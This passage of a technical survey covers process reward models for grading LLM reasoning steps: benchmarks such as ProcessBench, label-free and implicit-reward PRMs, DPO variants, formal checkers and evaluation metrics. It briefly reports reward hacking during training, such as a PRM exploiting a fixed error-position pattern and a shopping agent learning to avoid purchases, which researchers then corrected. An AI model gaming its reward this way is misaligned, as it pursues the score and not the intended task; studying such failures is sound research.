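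The judges' scores diverge again on harder problems. The larger Qwen PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*, which uses recent, open-ended problems. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges and PRMs on *Hard2Verify* and found that, with a few exceptions, the open models trailed the closed ones.

A cheap trained scorer is useful mainly because it saves money and time. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, paid between $10.70 and $27.20 per thousand solutions to have Claude Sonnet 5 find the first error, and a typical solution took 7 to 10 seconds. At those prices, judging the 680,000 solutions in one round of the DeepMind study's training would cost between about $7,000 and $18,500. A large company could afford that for one round, but training runs can have hundreds.

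### Step judgements from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without labels for steps or final answers. They insert a "+" or "−" after each step of a solution and measure the probability a language model assigns to each mark.

Suppose a solution has three steps. The model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after the first step and 0.3 after the second. If the second step nevertheless gets a "+", the model gives "+" a probability of 0.8 after the third. There are four possible verdicts:

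| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 63% |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 5% |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 22% |

The second step is the best candidate. Judging a single solution this way is unreliable, so Gadetsky and colleagues put many marked solutions into one long text. The model then reads each solution with the earlier ones and their marks as examples. They train a PRM by reinforcement learning to propose the error positions that make the whole text most probable. If the PRM marked the error at the same position in every solution, the model picked up the pattern and assigned the marks a high probability, wherever the errors really were. They had to correct the training to stop the PRM from exploiting this.

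With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the model, average F1 on ProcessBench rose from about 37 when it scored each solution alone to about 48 for the trained PRM. The gain was largest on the two olympiad-level parts, at around 13 points each. When choosing among eight solutions, the PRM was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for PRMs trained with labels.

The baseline of 37 is weak because that judge couldn't write anything before placing its marks. An F1 of 48 is far below what a good prompted judge achieves, but slightly above what the Qwen team's smaller PRM achieved with 860,000 judge-labelled samples. The method makes a model's judgements more consistent with one another, and many of the model's mistakes are apparently inconsistencies. It can't correct errors that the model makes consistently, because the training uses no outside information.

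### One yes-or-no question per step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues use a commercial "decision model", Jev 1.13, as the judge instead of training one. Given a yes-or-no question about a text, it outputs only a probability. In their method, DM-PRM, they put one question to the model about each step of an agent's run. The agents carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) or buy products in a simulated web shop (WebShop).

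The core question for household tasks is "did THIS step make progress toward completing the task?" The prompt lists what counts as progress, such as opening a place the agent hasn't searched yet or picking up an object the task needs, and what doesn't, such as repeating an earlier step. The scores therefore measure progress as the prompt defines it, not validity. On test runs that mixed expert and random actions, taking an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average and taking some other object scored 0.07.

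The decision model's input also includes how the run ended, so it might approve every step in a successful run. On ALFWorld this mostly didn't happen. The kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores, and the outcome explained only 7%.

Adding these scores to GRPO, which otherwise gives every step of a run the same credit, raised success from 66.3% to 90.0% on household tasks in familiar rooms and from 59.1% to 72.2% in the web shop. The scores cost less than $20 for a full household training run. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong thing, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. When the researchers compared every step with the average step, the agent learned to search instead of buying, and its purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes over three rounds of a pilot run. They fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and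 searches only with other searches.

Training uses no step labels, and Fan, Zheng and colleagues present the method as free of them. However, they chose the web-shop question by testing four wordings on scripted runs in which they already knew the good and bad steps. Anyone writing such a question for a new task would need a similar test. Fan, Zheng and colleagues also ran the decision model on ProcessBench and three other error-finding tests, but there they compared it with Claude Sonnet 5 on cost and speed, not accuracy. DM-PRM is therefore good evidence that a cheap general model can recognise progress in simple agent tasks, but it doesn't yet provide any that the model can tell whether a line of mathematics is valid.

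### Formal checkers

A formal checker is a program that applies fixed rules, so its verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat (2026) contrasts verdicts that a program checks with those that a PRM predicts. For example, a program can determine conclusively whether 13 × 37 = 481. Researchers have begun to train PRMs on labels from such tools, and *VeriBound* (2026) derives mathematical bounds on how well these PRMs generalise. *RelPRM* also trains a PRM on labels that a program has verified, and the PRM must then judge new steps without seeing the program's answers.

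Solutions are written in ordinary prose, which makes them hard to check formally. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use a language model to translate each solution into a simple logical language. The translation marks every statement as a given fact, an assumption, a definition, a known theorem or a conclusion, and records which earlier statements each conclusion depends on. Another language model then checks the conclusions one by one, and can call SymPy, an algebra program, and Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A conclusion follows from its premises if Z3 shows that the premises and the negation of the conclusion can't all be true.

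Hardly any conclusion depended on more than four earlier statements, which keeps the checks short. For a solution with 20 statements, giving the checker everything up to each point would mean 210 statements in total. With at most four premises each, the total is no more than 80.

The researchers counted over 90% of the statements in solutions to MATH problems as correctly translated. Translating whole solutions into Coq, a strict proof language, worked so badly that the verdicts were right for only 2% to 7% of solutions, compared with 92% to 96% for the looser method. The looser method's scores are high partly because most of the solutions were correct to begin with. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89.5% of the problems, so a checker that approved all of its solutions would have scored about 89.5%, while the looser method scored 95.7%. On ProcessBench the looser method, which needed no training, averaged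 74.1, compared with 78.3 for the larger Qwen PRM, though it was slightly ahead on one of the two olympiad-level parts.

A language model still chooses when to call the tools and how to interpret their output, so these verdicts aren't guarantees. Even a perfect checker can't catch translation errors, because it checks the formal statement and not the original sentence. Suppose the translator turns "the sum of the first ten odd numbers" into "the sum of the odd numbers up to ten". The checker will confirm that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 and reject the right answer of 100. The translator can also repair a flawed argument. Given "the average is 10, because there are ten numbers", it might produce the true theorem that the first n odd numbers average n. The checker would approve the theorem, and the solver would get credit for an argument it didn't make.

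Bhat discusses this problem for programs that take in ordinary text. Later checks cannot catch an error in the initial translation, because they rely on the translation being correct. He therefore requires every piece of text in the formal version to be an exact quotation from the source. This prevents the translator from inventing text, but testing is still needed to find out whether it has interpreted the text correctly.

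Formal checking therefore replaces judging the whole argument with judging the translation. This often helps, because comparing one sentence with one formula is easier than following a proof. But a formal checker's label is only as reliable as the translation, which a language model also produces in an automatic system.

### Can a judge check what it couldn't work out?

One might object that using a model to label steps is circular. The model's approval is worth little unless it can work out whether a step is true. But if it can, the policy, which is often the same model or a closely related one, would probably have got the step right in the first place.

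Judges get worse as problems get harder, which is some evidence that they fail because they can't solve the problems themselves. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 76.2 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench and 52.2 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini fell from 93.2 to 82.4. However, harder problems may also have longer solutions and subtler mistakes, which could explain the decline instead.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found more direct evidence by reading judgements in which models had accepted flawed olympiad proofs. In one case, the open model GPT-OSS-120B repeated the proof's invalid combination of inequalities and declared it sound. In another, the proof omitted part of a case analysis, and the judge made up the missing argument and gave the proof credit for it. All the models they tested made both kinds of error. Repeating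 the policy's mistake adds nothing to the policy's own confidence. A judge that fills in missing arguments may well be able to solve the problem, but it is no longer grading the proof as written.

The circularity can also affect the evaluation. Yang and colleagues warn that if one family of judges both supplies the training reward and grades the result, the test can't reveal the judges' errors. They recommend using an unrelated judge, held-out human labels, or something a program can check.

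Checking can be easier than solving when the step supplies something to check. Finding the factors of 481 takes some trial and error, but checking that 13 × 37 = 481 takes one multiplication. If the solver instead claims that 481 is prime, the judge has to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on until 13 divides it, which is the work the solver should have done. Claims that there are no further cases, which are common in proofs, pose a similar problem.

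Naik and colleagues also provide the best evidence for the reply. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, reached 76.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, reached 87.7%. This gap is smaller than one might expect from how differently small open models and the leading ones perform at solving such problems. The small models' main error was accepting too many flawed proofs, and they changed their verdicts more often than the leading models when asked again.

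Better prompts closed much of the gap. The researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find errors it had missed. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of 12 prompts exposed the right error. One prompt tells the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. However, some of these prompts also rejected over a third of the correct proofs. A further search produced a panel of 12 calls that accepts a proof if at least eight of them accept it. On one of the three test sets, this panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, ahead of the leading models.

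In STEPWISER, Xiong and colleagues started the judge and the policy from the same model, and the judge still caught enough of the policy's mistakes to raise the policy's accuracy by about six points. But the judge was trained on rollouts that a program had checked against known answers, so it had information that the policy alone didn't.

The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. A judge can find errors in solutions that it might not have been able to write, and even a copy of the policy can catch some of the policy's mistakes. The objection is much more convincing for mistakes that the judge and the policy share, since asking the same model again, or in 12 different ways, may produce the same error each time. It also applies in part to the successful panel, because its designers chose the prompts and the threshold of eight votes by comparing the verdicts with grades that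 human experts had already given the proofs.

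## Preferences as judgements of steps

A judge needs a standard of correctness to pass or fail a step, but can often decide more easily which of two steps is better. A labeller who isn't sure whether the n² formula needs a proof may still be certain that quoting it is better than writing "the tenth odd number is 21". Two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better, form a preference pair. Developers can train a reward model on such pairs, or train the policy on them directly.

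Estimates can also be less accurate when they are used to compare steps rather than score them. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trains on pairs of candidate steps that follow the same prefix, so the estimates only need to show which step has the better chance of success. If the true chances are 80% and 40% and the estimates are 30% and 10%, both estimates are far too low, but their order is right. Ranking the two steps by value also ranks them by progress, because the shared prefix gives both the same starting value.

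### "Better than" and "correct"

Bradley-Terry preferences depend only on differences between scores, so a preference doesn't show whether either step is right. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. When a reward model compares steps, the prefix takes the place of the prompt, so all the scores after one prefix can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the preferences.

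Suppose two reward models, A and B, learn from the same preferences on the odd-numbers problem:

| Candidates | Preferred step | Other step | Scores from A | Scores from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both valid | "The tenth odd number is 19." | "19 is prime." | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Both invalid | "The tenth odd number is 21." | "The tenth odd number is 20." | 2 and 1 | −4 and −5 |

Both models predict a 73% preference in each row, so they fit the labels equally well, even though only B's scores indicate that the second pair is wrong. A reward model's scores might still track correctness, but its training doesn't require this.

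This ambiguity matters to someone who wants to know whether a finished solution is sound, but not to someone training a policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt have the same best policy, so a developer who wants the policy to write better steps loses nothing by using preferences.

### Training a policy on preferences

Reinforcement learning against a reward model penalises the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model. The policy should maximise

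average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to an answer. The number β sets how much it costs to drift. For any reward r, this objective has a known best policy:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e, or about 2.7.

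Rafailov and colleagues turn this formula around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. The last term cancels:

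P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to minimise −log P on the labelled pairs. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward because it acts as a reward, although nobody trained a model to output it.

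The term that cancels, Z(x), carried the absolute level of the reward. It is large when the reference model often writes good answers to the prompt and small when it mostly writes bad ones. Without it, the implicit reward measures an answer relative to what the reference model would have written, however good or bad that is.

DPO can make the preferred step less likely. Suppose the policy starts identical to the reference and writes the preferred step 2% of the time and the other step 4% of the time. If training lowers these to 1% and 0.5%, P rises from 50% to 53% with β = 0.1, so the training loss improves. The lost probability has gone to steps outside the pair, which the preference does not cover.

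### Finding the step at fault

When the pair consists of two whole solutions, the preference doesn't identify which step decided it. Suppose two solutions add the first ten odd numbers. One averages the first and last numbers, multiplies by ten and gets 100. The other soundly pairs the numbers into five 20s, but then multiplies 5 by 20 and gets 110. DPO lowers the probability of the whole second solution, including the pairing. If both solutions had opened with the same words, the terms for those words would have cancelled in the loss. But the same sound step can appear in different words in the two solutions, and training then raises the probability of one version and lowers that of the other, even though both are correct.

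Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, blamed this problem for DPO's small benefit in long mathematical solutions, where the first error often comes midway. They compared single steps instead. Each training example has a problem, some correct steps, a correct next step and an incorrect next step. The loss is the same as in DPO, except that the problem and the correct steps together replace the prompt. Both candidates follow the same text, so only the steps can account for the preference.

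To build the pairs, they had the model solve problems with known answers and kept the solutions that reached a wrong answer. A person or GPT-4 then checked each solution step by step until the first error, which became the rejected step. For the preferred step, the model continued from the correct steps several times. Training on about 10,000 pairs for fewer than 500 steps raised accuracy on MATH by nearly 3% for models with over 70 billion parameters. The model's own steps worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, which were too unlike its own writing.

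Later methods differ mainly in how they find the worse step:

- Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, generate solutions that start to go wrong at a step they have chosen, so nobody has to look for the error.
- Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, use a tree search to mark preferences between steps.
- Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a PRM without outside step labels and use its scores for all the steps.
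- The 2026 method that needs only the order of two steps draws new pairs from the current policy in every round, so that the examples keep up with the policy's writing.

What counts as a "better" step depends on the method. In Step-DPO, the preferred step is meant to be valid and the rejected one invalid. A tree search that rates steps by the answers they lead to measures value rather than validity, so its preferred step may be invalid.

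### Step preferences in a search system

*PRO-Step*, which trains a model to look up documents before it answers, combines both meanings. The policy writes up to three alternative next steps at each point and builds a tree of partial solutions. Each step then gets a rating:

rating = quality of the branches below it + 0.3 × PRM verdict

A step's quality mostly reflects how closely the answers further down match the right one. The PRM's verdict is 1 if it approves the step and 0 if it doesn't. An approved step with a quality of 0.5 gets a rating of 0.8 and beats a rejected step with a quality of 0.7, but approval can't make up for a quality difference of more than 0.3. Steps that follow the same prefix but have different ratings become preference pairs.

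The researchers kept only the 15,877 pairs in which the preferred step also led to a clearly better answer. With this filter, the PRM seems to mainly rule out steps that reach good answers by luck. Training on all 39,578 pairs gave almost the same accuracy.

They also tried other ways of using the pairs. The table shows how often the trained policy's answer exactly matched the right one, averaged over five question-answering test sets:

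| Training method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| DPO, with the PRM's verdicts in the ratings | 34.5% |
| DPO, without the PRM | 32.7% |
| Imitating only the preferred steps | 30.2% |
| KTO, which labels each step good or bad on its own | 28.0% |

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single examples instead of pairs. The researchers marked every preferred step as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, even though a rejected step may be sound and just not as good as the preferred one. This could explain why KTO did worst, but its learning rate was also only a quarter of DPO's, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

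The gain from the PRM is small and depends on the weight. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.3, exact match was 33.4%, and with 0.5 it was 31.4%, lower than with no PRM. There is no obvious reason why a middling weight should be the worst. Probably, results vary by a point or two between training runs, and the researchers picked the best of the weights they tried.

The PRM had a larger effect on trace errors. Among right answers, the share with at least one flawed earlier step fell from 40.3% to 26.8%, while the number of right answers in a sample of 1,500 questions rose from 447 to 474. However, the same model, QwQ-32B, labelled the PRM's training data and counted the flaws in this test. It was also told to mark a step bad unless the step made a verifiable contribution. A true statement that contributed nothing, such as "19 is prime", would count as a flaw, so part of the improvement may be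 in concision rather than validity.

An attempt to improve the pairs failed badly. When the policy got a question wrong, the researchers showed it the PRM's written criticism, had it try again from the last sound step, and added the results to the training data. The policy's accuracy at telling preferred steps from rejected ones in the training pairs rose from 81% to 91%, but its exact match fell from 34.5% to 23.8%. The retries were full of comments on the criticism, and the policy apparently learned to imitate this kind of text, which made no sense without the criticism. This agrees with Lai and colleagues' finding that a model learns best from steps in its own style.

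### Step scores from whole-solution labels

DPO on whole solutions leaves the faulty step unidentified, but a model trained this way still produces a number for every step. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm turns the implicit reward into a sum with one term per token. Adding up the terms for one step gives that step a score:

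step score = β × log(trained model's probability of the step / reference model's probability)

Suppose β is 0.1 and two steps follow the same prefix. The trained model gives the first step a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.01, so its score is 0.1 × log 2, or +0.069. The second step has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, so its score is 0.1 × log 0.25, or −0.139. The sigmoid of the difference, 0.208, gives a 55% probability that the first step is preferred. Training has reversed the order of the two steps, since the reference model was four times as likely to write the second as the first.

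Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proposed using these scores as a PRM. They took 33,000 mathematics problems, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They trained the model either with DPO, on pairs of one right and one wrong solution, or with other losses, some of which don't need pairs. They call the step scores free because the training needs no step labels.

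*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents, with preferences between whole runs:

P(run 1 preferred to run 2) = sigmoid(sum of step scores in run 1 − sum of step scores in run 2)

This formula uses only the sum of a solution's step scores. If a failed solution has three steps, scores of 0, −0.3 and 0 fit its label as well as −0.1 for every step. As with Jia and colleagues' PRM, the model can learn which step is at fault only from many solutions.

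### What the implicit reward equals

Yuan and colleagues prove a result about the running score, which is the sum of the step scores so far. Imagine every way in which the reference model might complete the solution, and give each completed solution its own implicit reward. Then

running score = β × log(average of e^(final score / β))

where the average is over the reference model's completions, weighted by how likely it is to write them.

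This is easy to check with two endings. Suppose the trained model is twice as likely as the reference to write the steps so far, as for the first step in the example, so the running score is +0.069. The reference gives each of two possible endings a probability of 50%, while the trained model gives them 80% and 20%. The ratios for the two completed solutions are 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Their average is 2, the same as the ratio before the ending.

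The result assumes that the reward is exactly a log ratio between two language models that write from left to right, and that the reference model gives some probability to everything the trained model might write. It assumes nothing about training. The ratios average out correctly because the trained model's probabilities for all the endings add up to one, which would also be true of a model trained on random labels. The formula therefore can't show that the scores track correct reasoning. If they do, it is because training on outcome labels led the model to give right solutions higher final scores. Even then, the running score reflects how well the reference model would do from that point, so it is closer to a measure of value than of validity.

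Yuan and colleagues also prove that the running score lies between the average final score and the highest one. In the example, the final scores are +0.116 and −0.022, so the running score of 0.069 lies between their average, 0.047, and their maximum, 0.116. They compare the average to soft rollout labels and the maximum to hard ones, and argue that because soft labels are too low and hard labels too high, a score in between should be more accurate. But *Math-Shepherd*'s labels come from answers that a program has checked, whereas these final scores are the trained model's own. A score between two estimates also isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either of them.

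Valid steps can also get negative scores, which matters for detecting errors. The trained model can make some next steps more likely only by making others less likely, so the average score of the reference model's own next steps can never be above zero. Suppose the reference model writes each of two valid steps half the time, and the trained model writes one 70% of the time and the other 30%. Their scores are +0.034 and −0.051. A routine step that the reference model writes 90% of the time can't score above 0.011, even if the trained model writes it every time.

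Yuan and colleagues also noticed that both models may assign a high probability to a good step and a low probability to a bad one, which makes the two steps' scores hard to tell apart. They consider this useful in reinforcement learning, where it keeps the policy from overtraining on steps it already handles well, but undesirable for choosing among finished solutions.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. PRIME keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, using only whether each final answer was right. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME combines the implicit rewards with the reward for the final answer, and compares each solution with others to the same problem. The trained model improved on its starting point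 by 15.1% on average. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. Neither result separates the effect of the step scores from that of the answer checks.

### Do implicit rewards find errors?

Yuan and colleagues tested their PRMs by best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, with solutions from three models. Accuracy averaged 50.4% for the DPO version and 47.8% for their own version of *Math-Shepherd*, which took at least 38 times as much computation to develop. But this test grades only final answers, and much of the gain didn't come from the reward training. The three models averaged 39.1% with a single solution, and scoring solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without reward training, using its plain log-probabilities instead of the ratio, already raised this to 45.8%.

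The versions that learned to score solutions well also got worse at writing them. The DPO version's accuracy when solving the problems itself fell from 45.2% before training to 25.8%. The KTO version was the worst scorer of the four main versions but the only one that got better at solving problems (46.6%).

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tested step judgement directly by running two implicit-reward PRMs from the PRIME project, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, on ProcessBench. The two scored 31.2 and 31.3, compared with 56.5 for Qwen's PRM trained on human labels. The EurusPRMs passed only 18% to 44% of the sound solutions, depending on problem difficulty. This could be because valid steps often get low implicit rewards, but the test doesn't establish the cause. In over 40% of solutions, the lowest score fell on the final step, so the two PRMs may have judged the answer more than the reasoning.

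These PRMs differed from Qwen's in their training solutions and method as well as their labels, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure how much worse implicit rewards are than human step labels. It does show that a PRM trained this way can still be poor at locating errors, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee a good judge of steps. Qwen's PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels scored 28.9 on the same test, slightly below both EurusPRMs. Implicit rewards may therefore be a reasonable substitute for rollout labels, though not for human ones.

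### Ranking the steps within a solution

Preferences can also help a developer who already has step labels. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, argue that an ordinary PRM classifies each step separately and so misses how the steps depend on one another. Their model, PQM, learns to rank steps by value instead. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), which also tries this method, explains that the loss penalises a PRM for ranking a worse step above a better one and accounts for the size of the gap between them.

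Suppose a solution pairs the odd numbers correctly and then claims that five 20s make 110. An ordinary PRM learns to score the first step near 1 and the second near 0. A ranking loss requires only that the first score be well above the second. Li and Li report that PQM, which uses a ranking loss, beats classifiers across several policies, base models and benchmarks. However, a loss based purely on comparisons, like preferences between answers, does not determine the absolute level of the scores.

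### Restoring an absolute scale

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, try to give step scores a fixed meaning. Their method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), estimates for each step the probability h that the solution goes wrong there, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. "Going wrong" means entering a state from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The probability that a solution is still on course after t steps is

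S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_t)

and each step's score is log(1 − h). If three steps have h values of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.6, S falls to 0.9, then 0.855, then 0.342. The step scores are −0.11, −0.05 and −0.92, so most of the blame goes to the third step.

Unlike a preference, these numbers can indicate that both candidates are wrong. For example, "the tenth odd number is 21" might get an h of 0.90 and "the tenth odd number is 20" an h of 0.95. The first is still better, but neither is likely to lead to a correct answer.

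Training raises the final S when a solution's answer is right. When the answer is wrong, training lowers the final S and raises the probability that the solution first went wrong at the labelled step. Like Jia and colleagues' method, CRM therefore assumes that a solution with a right answer has no wrong steps, so its scale measures the chance of a right answer rather than the validity of the steps.

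Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained all five kinds of reward model on *Math-Shepherd*'s data with the same base model. They compared them on MATH problems in two ways. In best-of-N, the reward model chose among 128 finished solutions. In beam search, it repeatedly chose which partial solutions to continue, which depends much more on the step scores. (The two columns come from different Qwen models, so only the rows within each column are comparable.)

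| Reward model | Training labels | Best of 128 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | final answer | 49.2% | 60.7% |
| Implicit rewards | final answer | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary PRM | steps | 54.6% | 60.1% |
| PQM | steps | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| CRM | final answer and first error | 56.6% | 64.1% |

Implicit rewards did better than the ORM at choosing finished solutions but eight points worse in beam search, although both learned from the same labels. This is stronger evidence against implicit rewards as judges of steps than the EurusPRM result, where the training data differed. Beam search has to compare partial solutions with different prefixes, and implicit rewards have no common scale for comparing them. However, the researchers were testing their own method against their own versions of the others, which they may not have tuned as carefully.

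They also ranked solutions to different problems together and measured whether the correct ones came near the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On grade-school problems, CRM scored 0.850, the ordinary PRM 0.845 and PQM 0.799. PQM's lower score fits the expectation that a model trained on rankings within a solution has no reliable common scale across problems. On the harder MATH problems, the scores were closer, at 0.801, 0.781 and 0.776 respectively.

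In the same researchers' reinforcement learning experiments, PRIME did better than a policy rewarded only for right answers on three of six benchmarks, worse on two and the same on one, which is little support for its step scores. CRM beat the answer-only policy on all six without checking any answers during reinforcement learning. Its largest lead was on the 2024 AIME, where it solved 43.3% of the problems against 30.0%, a difference of only four problems out of 30.

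CRM's advantage depends on labels that locate the first error. Without these labels, its accuracy at choosing solutions fell from 47.0% with eight candidates to 38.2% with 128, below the 44.8% of a majority vote. With 128 candidates, using a tenth of the labels raised accuracy to 47.6%, and using half raised it to 55.0%. The labels came from *Math-Shepherd*'s rollouts, so their errors about where a solution went wrong affect even CRM's absolute scale.

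## How learned step judgements are tested

Developers can test whether a PRM picks solutions with correct answers, or whether it finds the bad step in a flawed solution. In best-of-N, which tests the first ability, the PRM chooses one of N solutions to a problem and a program checks that solution's answer. This needs no step labels, so it works in any field where programs can check answers. For example, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had PRMs choose among computer programs and then ran tests on the chosen ones. A PRM trained on mathematics did about as well as one trained on code.

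To test whether a PRM finds bad steps, researchers need solutions in which someone has already found them.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 such solutions to problems from four existing test sets: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (mostly school competitions), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some models put a blank line after every sentence and others almost never did, so the researchers removed all the line breaks and had a language model divide the text into steps again.

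One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. Its third step then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) (cos 30° is positive and cos 150° is negative), and the final answer is wrong. A PRM gets credit only if it identifies the third step as the error.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated over olympiad solutions when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves. The researchers therefore showed them reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had withheld from their labellers. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three people agreed on which step was wrong or agreed that there was no error. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among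 the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 48%.

The researchers started with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, but the annotators also found errors in the reasoning behind 3.5% of the right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and just over half on Omni-MATH.

### The F1 score

The F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of two rates:

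F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM names the first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. On the GSM8K part, the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels had a = 53.1% and b = 95.3%, so

F1 = 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2

An ordinary average would give 74.2. The difference between the ordinary average and F1 is much larger for a very lenient PRM. The team's PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found 4.0% of the errors on Omni-MATH and passed 95.0% of the sound solutions, so its ordinary average is 49.5 but its F1 is 7.7.

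Testers also have to choose a cut-off score below which a step counts as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. For two PRMs whose scores weren't probabilities, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark and used it for all four parts. A cut-off that suits grade-school problems may not suit olympiad ones, so some of a PRM's errors on the harder parts could come from the cut-off.

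Long solutions also make the test harder. If a PRM wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it passes 86% of sound five-step solutions but only 74% of ten-step ones. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps in the GSM8K part and 8.7 in the OlympiadBench part, so a PRM that judged single steps equally well in both would still get a lower F1 on the olympiad problems.

### Why the two tests can disagree

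To compare label sources, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team also ran best-of-8 on seven mathematics test sets. The PRM trained on the team's own rollout labels did best, with 65.9% of answers correct, followed by the PRMs trained on the judge's labels (65.3%) and on human labels (64.9%). On ProcessBench, the same three PRMs ranked in the opposite order.

The reversal is small, since the three best-of-8 results are within one point of each other. A majority vote beat all three with 66.2%, and a fourth PRM, trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s public rollout labels, came last on both tests. Still, the results show that a PRM can be much better at finding errors without being better at picking answers.

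One reason is that best-of-N can reward a PRM for overlooking errors. Suppose the policy writes two solutions to the odd-numbers problem. One gives the average as 10 because there are ten numbers, and reaches the correct answer, 100. The other contains a subtle slip and reaches 110. A strict PRM gives the first solution 0.2 for its bad reason, but it only partly penalizes the slip and gives the second 0.6, so it picks 110. A lenient PRM gives the first solution 0.9 and picks 100. The strict PRM judges the bad reason more accurately, but scores worse on this problem as a result.

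A perfect judge of steps wouldn't have this problem as long as one of the candidates was sound, because a sound solution has the right answer. But on hard questions there may be no sound candidate. The test then gives credit only for picking a flawed solution that happens to end in the right answer, and a good PRM won't necessarily score that solution above the other flawed ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench cases with a right answer but a wrong step. The table shows how often each PRM correctly located the first error. Their average gives the four parts of ProcessBench equal weight, although they contain 7, 94, 161 and 259 of these cases. The last column weights every case equally.

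| PRM | Best-of-8 | Errors found, average of four parts | Errors found, all 521 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels | 64.3% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Trained on PRM800K | 64.9% | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 53.9% | 55.7% |

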